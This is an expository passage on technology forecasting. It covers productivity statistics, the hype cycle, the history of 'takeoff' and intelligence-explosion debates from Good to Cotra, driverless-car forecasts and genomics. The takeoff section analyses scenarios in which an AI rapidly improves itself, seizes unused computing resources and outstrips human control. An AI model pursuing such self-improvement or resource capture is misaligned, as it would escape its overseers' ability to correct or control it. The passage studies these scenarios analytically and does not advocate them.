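David and Wright warned that such a match could easily be a coincidence. They also pointed out that manufacturers had sold the personal computer as a machine for any purpose, which helped it spread but left each business to work out how it would improve a particular job. Businesses had much less to work out when they put an electric motor on a lathe.

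### The surge of 1995 to 2004

American productivity growth picked up just as economists were getting used to the paradox. Crafts used work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to divide growth in output per hour into its sources, shown below. Information and communications technology (ICT) covers computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
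|---|---|---|---|
| Growing use of ICT | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Rising efficiency of ICT makers | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **1.36** | **1.54** | **2.43** |

ICT accounts for the entire acceleration in these figures. About three-fifths of the increase after 1995 came from businesses using more ICT, and the rest came from the industries that produced it.

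The consultancy McKinsey looked at the same years by industry and traced almost all of the net acceleration in productivity growth to six sectors: retailing, wholesaling, share trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In retailing, Walmart's large stores and computerised supply system forced competitors to improve. Gains and losses in the rest of the economy roughly cancelled out. This pattern was closer to the concentrated growth Harberger compared to mushrooms than to the broad growth of the 1920s, which he compared to yeast.

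Economists disagreed about whether computers had also produced spillovers like those from redesigned factories. Estimates available in 2001 showed TFP growth outside ICT manufacturing rising from 0.51 to 1.13 points a year, which looked like evidence of spillovers. That rise disappears in the revised estimates above, which also include the recession year of 2001. Robert Gordon, who was sceptical of the "new economy", argued that the boom itself had temporarily raised productivity. But growth in output per hour stayed high after the boom ended in 2001, when firms were spending less on computers.

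Western Europe bought the same technology but had no such surge in productivity. Output per hour in the 15 countries then in the European Union grew by 2.4% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by only 1.5% a year from 1995 to 2006. Many economists blamed rules that made it harder for European shops and service companies to expand or reorganise.

During the American surge, from 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by an average of 2.8% a year. From 2005 to 2015 it grew by an average of 1.3% a year, as slowly as in the years that had puzzled Solow. The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008.

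Some people again blamed the slowdown on measurement, since search engines, maps and social networks were free and added little to recorded output. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if growth had continued at its earlier rate. Even generous estimates of what free digital services were worth to their users fell far short of that. Growth had also slowed by similar amounts in other countries, whether or not they used digital technology heavily.

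### Crafts turns the puzzle around

Crafts argued that computers had made an unusually large and early contribution to growth. In the table above, ICT accounts for 0.68 percentage points of growth a year between 1974 and 1990, before the surge, when economists were discussing the absence of gains from computers. Steam contributed 0.38 points a year in Britain at its peak, which it took far longer to reach. "Perhaps the true paradox", Crafts wrote, "is that so much was expected of ICT." Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, likewise describes the gains from ICT as unprecedented in speed and size compared with those from early steam.

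ICT still compares well with steam under less favourable assumptions. Removing the effect of hedonic prices lowers the figure for ICT to about 0.5 points. Jorgenson and Stiroh used a broader definition of income and estimated that the use of ICT capital added 0.32 points a year between 1973 and 1990. The equivalent figure for steam engines and railways at their peak was 0.18.

Electricity's contribution to growth was closer to that of ICT. In his 2001 paper, Crafts estimated it at 0.56 percentage points a year between 1899 and 1929 and 0.98 in the 1920s, its best decade. Spillovers in factories made up 0.7 points of the 1920s figure, but Bakker and colleagues later estimated them at 0.16. Substituting their estimate, which is a rough adjustment because the methods differ, reduces electricity's contribution in the 1920s to about 0.44 points, less than that of ICT before 1990.

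Comparing computers with earlier technologies does not explain why total productivity growth had fallen. In the 1970s and 1980s, computers added to growth while something else reduced it. People who expected computers to offset the whole slowdown were expecting more than steam or electricity had contributed at a similar stage.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve*, a paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson first published in 2018, combined the arguments from delay and bad measurement. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain people, redesign its procedures and often develop new products. This work is an investment that costs money now and pays off later, but accountants mostly record it as an ordinary expense. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments and too high when they benefit from them. On a graph,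 the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and sells $10 million of goods a year. In year 1, it takes ten people off their usual work to redesign its ordering system around computers. In year 2, they return to their old jobs, and the new system lets the firm sell slightly more than before.

| Year | Goods sold | Unrecorded investment | Measured output per worker | Full output per worker |
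|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0m | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $10.2m | none | $102,000 | $102,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1 and then rises by 13% in year 2. The employees are actually as productive as ever in year 1, when they make $9 million of goods and a system that costs $1 million, and the true improvement in year 2 is 2%. Growth accounting also misclassifies the year 2 gain. The extra $200,000 is a 20% return on the $1 million system, but the system is missing from the accounts, so the gain appears as TFP growth with no visible cause.

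The error in measured growth depends on whether unrecorded investment grows faster or slower than the firm's other output. If the firm spent a constant share of its output on redesigning some part of its business every year, the unrecorded investment and unrecorded capital would tend to offset each other, and measured growth would be about right.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the unrecorded investment that accompanied American spending on computers and software. With that investment included, total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in the official figures. They found the largest effect for software, in which firms were still investing heavily.

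The J-curve paper estimates the investment from stock market values because it does not appear in company accounts. Earlier research had found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with roughly ten dollars of a company's market value, and the paper interprets such gaps as the value of training, procedures and other unrecorded assets. But share prices can also reflect market power or a bubble, and both were present in the late 1990s.

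The theory is also easy to misuse, because a believer in any technology can call disappointing figures the bottom of the J. To test that claim, a researcher needs separate evidence that firms are making the hidden investments, such as spending on training or consultants, and a date by which the benefits should appear.

### The hype cycle

The idea that disappointment comes before success also has a popular version, a curve drawn in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research company Gartner. It shows expectations of a new technology climbing from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", dropping into a "trough of disillusionment", and recovering along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner has published yearly charts ever since, placing technologies along the curve and estimating how many years each will take to reach the plateau.

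The hype cycle curve plots expectations, unlike the J-curve, which describes errors in productivity figures. Fenn based the hype cycle on experience, not data. Gartner's analysts decide where to place each technology, so a chart showing technologies spaced along the curve is not evidence that technologies follow it.

The investor Michael Mullany traced more than 200 technologies through the charts for 2000 to 2016. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve in roughly the expected order. Some important technologies barely appeared in the charts before they were in wide use.

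The Economist extended this kind of analysis in 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover. Academic case studies have also found that the course and duration of hype vary widely. These results depend on how researchers define a technology and judge its success, but they give little support to the common inference that a technology now in the disappointment stage will go on to widespread use.

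The paperless office roughly fits Gartner's hype cycle, with early excitement, two decades of ridicule and then a lasting decline in paper use. The Fifth Generation machines caused as much excitement and then as much disappointment, but nobody builds them today.

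## How "takeoff" became a term in AI forecasting, 1958 to 2026

The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project wanted computers that could give expert advice. Since the 1950s, a few mathematicians and novelists had been thinking about the stranger possibility that computers might one day design better computers. They worked out most of the idea decades before anyone called it a takeoff.

### The idea, from von Neumann to Kurzweil

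In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died the year before, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress. This progress seemed to von Neumann to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value becomes infinite. Much like Henry Adams, von Neumann apparently meant that ordinary progress was accelerating, and did not mean superhuman machines.

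In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000, but nobody did.

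Good's argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might slow down even as the machines get cleverer. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Good offered no equations. Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, published some in 1985. He treated people and machines as one community of computer scientists, whose growth depended on AI spending and computing power per dollar. In his model, the community becomes infinitely large by a definite date.

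Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity", which he first used in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Fisher and Severini note that he was then surer that a singularity would happen than of its cause, which he said could not yet be predicted and did not matter. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he gave four possible causes: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain.

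Vinge also gave dates, because a friend had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it never arrived, he wrote, we would see hardware progress level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". His prediction is therefore much easier to check than Adams's, and its deadline is four years away.

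In an e-mail of October 1997, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020. If it kept moving a year earlier every year, he calculated, it would arrive in 2008. He admitted that this was his oddest method yet. The programmer Hal Finney replied that, in his experience, the singularity stayed about 20 to 30 years in the future.

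The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the singularity would follow from a law of history. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but said that a new technology then takes over with a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he extended this "law of accelerating returns" back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

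The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, disagreed with him. Modis had compiled a list of major milestones, from the origin of the universe to the internet, and found that an S-curve also fitted them. If change followed that curve, its pace was near its peak around 2000 and would soon decline. He argued that a series of S-curves can add up to one large S-curve.

The milestones cannot settle the argument, because an S-curve looks like an exponential before its turning point. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will get more crowded towards the present.

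### The first hard and soft takeoffs

Vinge's 1993 essay describes an "intellectual runaway" but does not call it a takeoff. The earliest datable uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" for this event are also Vinge's, from 1998. That year, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that 13 did, that Vinge replied, and that an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians e-mail list. The list's members hoped that technology would transform human life.

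Vinge must therefore have written his answers by early September. He said in them that a "slow transition (soft takeoff)" would be much safer, and that a hard takeoff during an arms race was one of the few really deadly possibilities. He did not define "hard takeoff", which suggests that he expected readers to understand the phrase or had used it before.

In the discussion itself, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote on 12 September that improving human brains would have a "relatively long takeoff time", and that he expected AI to get there first. Four days later, Vinge listed three possible futures, with no singularity, a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. He thought a "very hard takeoff" was most likely, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the next most likely outcome was that no singularity would happen because people would never learn to manage such complicated software.

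Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as a mind going from human-equivalent intelligence or less to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". Vinge (2005) wrote in his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, that a soft takeoff would take years and that people might even disagree about when it began and ended. He wrote that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

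By early 2008 the software developer Brad Templeton wanted "the Takeoff" to replace "the singularity". In *Better word than "singularity"* he objected that nothing in Vinge's idea becomes infinite, and pointed out that people were already talking about hard and soft takeoffs. He explained the metaphor as leaving the ground with a sudden acceleration.

No known document connects this usage with Rostow, and none of these texts mentions him. Hanson is an economist, and economists knew Rostow's term, so an indirect influence is possible. But anyone who had seen an aeroplane could have thought of the image without reading Rostow. The novelist Gregory Benford, commenting on Vinge in 1998, wrote of a small part of humanity that "takes off beyond view".

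In Rostow's use of the metaphor, economies settle into normal, steady growth after takeoff, whereas in a hard takeoff AI progress keeps accelerating.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky defended the scenario people now call "foom", in which a single AI project improves itself so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each split atom causes slightly less than one further split on average but runs away if it causes slightly more. He argued that a small change in an AI could similarly have a huge effect.

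LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* summarises two of his other reasons. People differ little from chimpanzees genetically but can do vastly more, so a few changes may raise intelligence steeply. There may also be a large stock of unused resources, such as computers, that a new AI could take over at once.

Hanson thought that progress in AI came from many small insights, which take years to accumulate and which projects can copy or buy from one another. So he expected no project to get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. But *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* stresses that he did not expect AI's effects to be slow. He thought the time the world economy takes to double might fall to months, probably because engineers had learned to copy human brains into computers.

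Hanson based this on what he called growth modes. In his round figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry spread. Farming made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and industry made it 60 times as fast again. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

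Hanson's argument from history is serious, and its conclusion is far more dramatic than the record of steam or electricity would suggest. But it rests on only two transitions, and economists have to guess at prehistoric output mainly from population estimates. It also gives no date for the next transition, and its modes are too coarse to show how abruptly a new one begins.

### What "slow" and "fast" came to mean

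The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced "hard" and "soft" with three speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Four years later the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring the economy instead of the machine. Their definitions, with the earlier ones, do not line up:

| Author | What the author measures | Slow or soft | Fast or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Time from human-equivalent intelligence or less to superintelligence | No definition | Days or hours |
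| Vinge, 2005 | Time to pass through the singularity | Years | Perhaps under 100 hours |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Time from human-level AI to AI far beyond all humanity combined | Decades or centuries | Minutes, hours or days |
| Christiano, 2018 | Doublings of world output | A four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling starts | No such four-year doubling comes first |

Bostrom called anything that took months or years "moderate". A two-year transition would therefore be soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom, and Christiano could not classify it without knowing how world output had changed. Under Christiano's definition, the outcome is neither slow nor fast if world output never doubles in a year.

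Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than Rostow's take-off. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. British output grew by about 1.2% a year between 1770 and 1800, the period that includes most of Rostow's take-off. At that rate, an economy takes 58 years to double.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's test to the past by looking for any period in which world output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. The only candidates were before 3000 BC, when the figures are least reliable. By this measure the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff, which agrees with the gradual acceleration Crafts and Harley found.

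*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a gradual takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous was happening while there was still time to test weaker systems and involve governments. But very powerful AI could also arrive sooner in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one, if AI starts to speed up research well before it reaches human level. One critic of the word "slow" made this point in the title *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

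### Two later yardsticks

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a model of AI takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, to when it could do all of them, and he avoids the phrase "human-level". His best guess was that doing all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as doing 20% of them. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used to train an AI with the quality of its algorithms.

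If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross. In Davidson's model, the time is shorter because AI that can do part of the research helps produce the next AI. His median estimate was about three years. This estimate depends heavily on the factor of 10,000, for which there is no direct evidence.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposed measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She supposed that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asked how many years of progress at the old human pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

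On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can speed up its own development only if machines also take over the physical work of making chips and supplying power, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI expect no takeoff. On that view, AI might add half a percentage point to growth, or only keep it from falling. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is close to the fast view, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the same year, is much closer to the no-takeoff view.

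Cotra's yardstick explains how two people can agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is five years away and still expect very different futures. She adds that people with the shortest forecasts often have a weaker idea of AGI in mind. If takeoff starts earlier because AGI is defined more weakly, but its end point stays the same, it lasts longer.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the chance of at least a century's progress within a decade at more than 50%, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In Cotra's terms, that pace would average at least ten years of progress per year.

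The same DeepMind report cites the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for signs of such an acceleration in economic data. He concluded that growth of 20% a year, roughly the rate in Christiano's slow takeoff, was a century or more away. His tests are useful evidence that no takeoff had begun when he ran them, but weaker evidence about the future, because they extend existing trends and would not detect a feedback loop that had not yet started.

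### The feedback loop in numbers

Two opposing effects determine whether AI research would speed up once AI did it. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Economists summarise the balance in one number, r. Each time research input doubles, software efficiency, or how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing, doubles r times.

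The simplest version of the model is

growth rate of software = constant × (research input)^r ÷ software level.

Dividing by the software level represents the growing difficulty. When software is twice as good, the same research produces only half the percentage growth. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Research input then rises in step with the software, and the equation becomes

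growth rate of software = constant × (software level)^(r − 1).

If r is 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is 1.2, growth speeds up, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, growth slows down, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows the total time needed when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
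|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 81 months | 60 months | 46 months |
| 1,024 times (10 doublings) | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 101 years | 20 years | 87 months |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 93 months |

The last figure is the sum of an endless series of ever shorter doubling times, 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 and so on, which equals 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. This is the "singularity" in its mathematical sense. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before month 93, though the calculation doesn't show when.

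r shows whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Suppose difficulty rises more gently, so that growth falls by only about 30% when software doubles, and returns to research are proportionally lower. Then r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the series ends after 179 months instead of 93.

As with S-curves, early data would hardly distinguish these cases. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 10.4 months if r were 1.2 and 13.8 months if it were 0.8. The 2020 paper that describes Solomonoff's work also proposes a model that reaches infinity, and notes that the exponential trends of the time fit that model well.

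### An argument about chips

A version of this calculation had already come up in the 1998 Extropians discussion, where Yudkowsky wrote that computer speeds doubled every two years, so computers that did their own research would need two years for the first doubling, one for the next, then six months, and their speed would reach infinity in four years. In the simple model, this is an r of 2.

Hanson objected that the number of people working on computers had grown greatly without making the doublings any faster. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example only to illustrate positive feedback. Another member, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and said he saw no reason for exponential growth to become explosive.

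Later research partly answers Hanson. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort doubled about four times over that period, while chip density doubled about 20 times. By this rough measure, r for chips was about 5. Progress stayed steady because the researchers were people, whose numbers grew slowly and did not depend on chip speed.

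Chips are a poor candidate for a rapid loop, even though an r of 5 looks explosive. Each new generation needs new factories, which take years to build, and components cannot shrink forever. Most of the recent debate therefore concerns software, which a company can change without building new factories.

### Estimates of r for AI software

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. That range includes both a loop that fades away and one that accelerates far more sharply than any in the table. They put the chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20%. These figures depend on judgement as well as data.

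Earlier estimates by the research group Epoch AI and others also fell on both sides of 1, at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition. None of these estimates covered a leading AI company's software developing its own successor.

The estimates are fragile because r is a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Suppose software becomes eight times as efficient, which is three doublings, while research input grows sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. Then r is about 1.2. If research input actually grew tenfold, r is 0.9, which is too low for an explosion. AI companies publish little about their research staff, and it is unclear how to weigh an hour of a brilliant researcher's time against a beginner's.

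Software progress is also hard to measure. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the individual improvements on small models and added others from published work, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from improvements that help only in very large models, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If software gains depend on growing amounts of computing, a self-improvement loop running on a fixed number of chips would gain less from its research than the historical figures imply.

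AI research also requires computing power, because researchers test ideas by training models. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before might have a million ideas waiting to be tested. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to see whether extra thinking could make up for limited computing. It could in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter. The data were too sparse to choose between the two versions, and an Epoch AI essay that year was titled *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

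There are other possible brakes:

- **Training time.** A company may have to train each new model from scratch, which can take months. Davidson concluded that this would slow the loop but probably not stop it, partly because better algorithms also shorten training.
- **Tasks that AI cannot speed up.** If AI does 90% of the work instantly but the other 10% takes as long as before, research becomes at most ten times as fast. Economists call such tasks weak links.
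- **A ceiling on software.** A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the algorithms. As software nears that limit, r must fall below 1.

A ceiling would turn the explosion into an S-curve, though possibly a very tall one. If r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings and then dropped, software would become about 1,000 times as good in under six years before progress slowed. Exponential growth must end, but that does not show it will end before AI has gone far beyond human ability.

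*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) both draw on the 2025 estimates. No measurement has yet placed r firmly above or below 1.

Even a high r would not show how soon people outside the laboratory would notice the acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that it could happen inside AI companies before they had deployed much of the resulting technology, so takeoff could be under way by Bostrom's measure but not by Christiano's. Finney had imagined something similar in 1998, with new ideas leaving the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, with more ideas available than people could put to use.

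## Driverless cars, genetic medicine and two technologies that beat their forecasts, since 2000

Developers had working driverless cars many years before the public could use them. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and California's governor rode to Google's headquarters in a Toyota Prius that steered itself, and the governor then signed a law allowing tests of such cars. Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" until people could experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported his looser forecast that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

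Other companies soon made bolder promises. Nissan (2013) and Ford (2016) announced theirs in press releases. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reported BMW's, and Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* later collected Baidu's and Lyft's.

| Made | By | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Commercially available | 2022 | Driverless taxis in part of Phoenix from 2020, but no such car on sale |
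| 2013 | Nissan | Several commercially viable models | 2020 | Nissan sold only systems that need an attentive driver |
| 2015 | Baidu | Driverless cars on sale in China | 2020 | None on sale by then |
| 2016 | Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 | Almost none |
| 2016 | Ford | High-volume taxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Never launched |
| 2016 | BMW | Fully autonomous car on the road | 2021 | Never launched |
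| 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover | Up to 20,000 cars giving a million rides a day | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None that year, and a small service in Austin from 2025 |

Brin's predictions were more accurate than most, and both of his dates were right if a taxi ride in one city counts. Google's project became the company Waymo, which began giving rides to selected people in Phoenix in 2017 with an employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service there to the public.

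Musk told investors he felt "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the following year, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019). Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports that he expected Tesla to be satisfied with the cars by the second quarter of 2020 and regulators to approve them at some point that year. But the software was not ready, so the plan failed before regulatory approval became relevant.

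Some people in the industry had warned against such dates. Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* quotes Gill Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute, as saying nobody was "even close" to a car that could drive itself anywhere in all conditions. By 2019 Ford's chief executive admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise launched a driverless taxi service in San Francisco, but lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

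### From a demonstration to a service

Passengers can learn very little about a driverless car's safety from a short ride. Brin said in 2012 that Google's cars had driven only about 50,000 miles without a person having to step in to prevent something dangerous, and that this was "not good enough". At that rate, a 20-mile demonstration would pass without such an incident about 2,499 times in 2,500. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, according to the benchmark the company now uses. Engineers therefore had to find and fix problems that most passengers would never see.

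It takes even more driving to prove that a car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked out how much in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09 × m ÷ 100 million).

This falls to 5% when *m* is 275 million miles. A company that wanted 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers would have to drive them that far without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the distance. If anyone died, the company would need more miles, and changes to the software during those years would weaken the evidence.

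The 2012 demonstration also relied on a database that people had gathered by driving ordinary cars, and an engineer sat in the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012). A company that relies on detailed maps has to make them for each new area and handle roads that have changed since. Brin said in 2012 that the software required a person to take over in construction zones.

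Cost was another obstacle. The Jaguar I-PACE that Waymo chose in 2018 started at $69,500 without self-driving equipment, according to Fortune (2018). A taxi company also has to pay for charging, cleaning, repairs and staff who help cars remotely. Waymo designed a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, but had only about 300 in service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

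Companies also needed permission to run driverless cars. California's 2012 law required a person at the wheel during tests, and the state's rules for cars without one took effect only in 2018. When a reporter asked who would get the ticket if a driverless car ran a red light, the governor said this would be "the easiest thing to work out", according to WGBH (2012). In July 2026, California police gained the power to report such a violation to the car's manufacturer.

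### Waymo at the end of 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It operates in 13 areas of the United States. Bloomberg estimates that roughly two-thirds of the fleet is in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

Waymo compared its 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the records of human drivers in the same cities. It found that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

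Independent research also found a large benefit, though a smaller one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results differ sharply for San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the institute found a crash rate only 35% lower, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to match the streets its cars use most, and its benchmark for San Francisco is 2.7 times the one for Los Angeles. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on which human driving and which crashes a study compares.

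Neither result shows whether the cars are safe on freeways, because Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three cars had entered a construction closure near San Francisco, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had already paused them once that year after similar incidents. Construction zones, which Brin had complained about 14 years earlier, were still a weak point.

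Driverless taxis are late by the standard of the 2010s promises. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) announced up to 20,000 I-PACEs "in the next few years", and Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said they would be built in the first two years of production. Waymo now aims to have 20,000 cars of all types by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). If it succeeds, it will reach that number about five years late. The 2018 plan also assumed that each car would give 50 rides a day, but Waymo's 4,000 cars give half a million rides a week, or about 18 a day each.

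There are also signs of fast growth. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated this to a million a week by early 2026, but Waymo did not reach that number by then, and the next doubling took up to 19 months. Yet in October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service area in a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), and it hoped to double its fleet by the end of the year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

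Driverless taxis are therefore in commercial service and may be starting to spread fast, but they are not widely used. Even 20,000 of them would be less than 0.01% of the cars and trucks on American roads.

### The genome and the medicine of 2010

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced that scientists had finished a first survey of the human genome, the complete set of a person's DNA. He said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He thought it conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know the word "cancer" only as the name of a constellation. Lewis Strauss had spoken similarly about famine in 1954.

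Clinton gave no date, but Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and the first treatments about five years later. In a 2001 article, he and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2010 people could take tests for their risk of up to a dozen common conditions. By 2020, they expected drugs designed using genetic knowledge for diabetes, high blood pressure and many other conditions.

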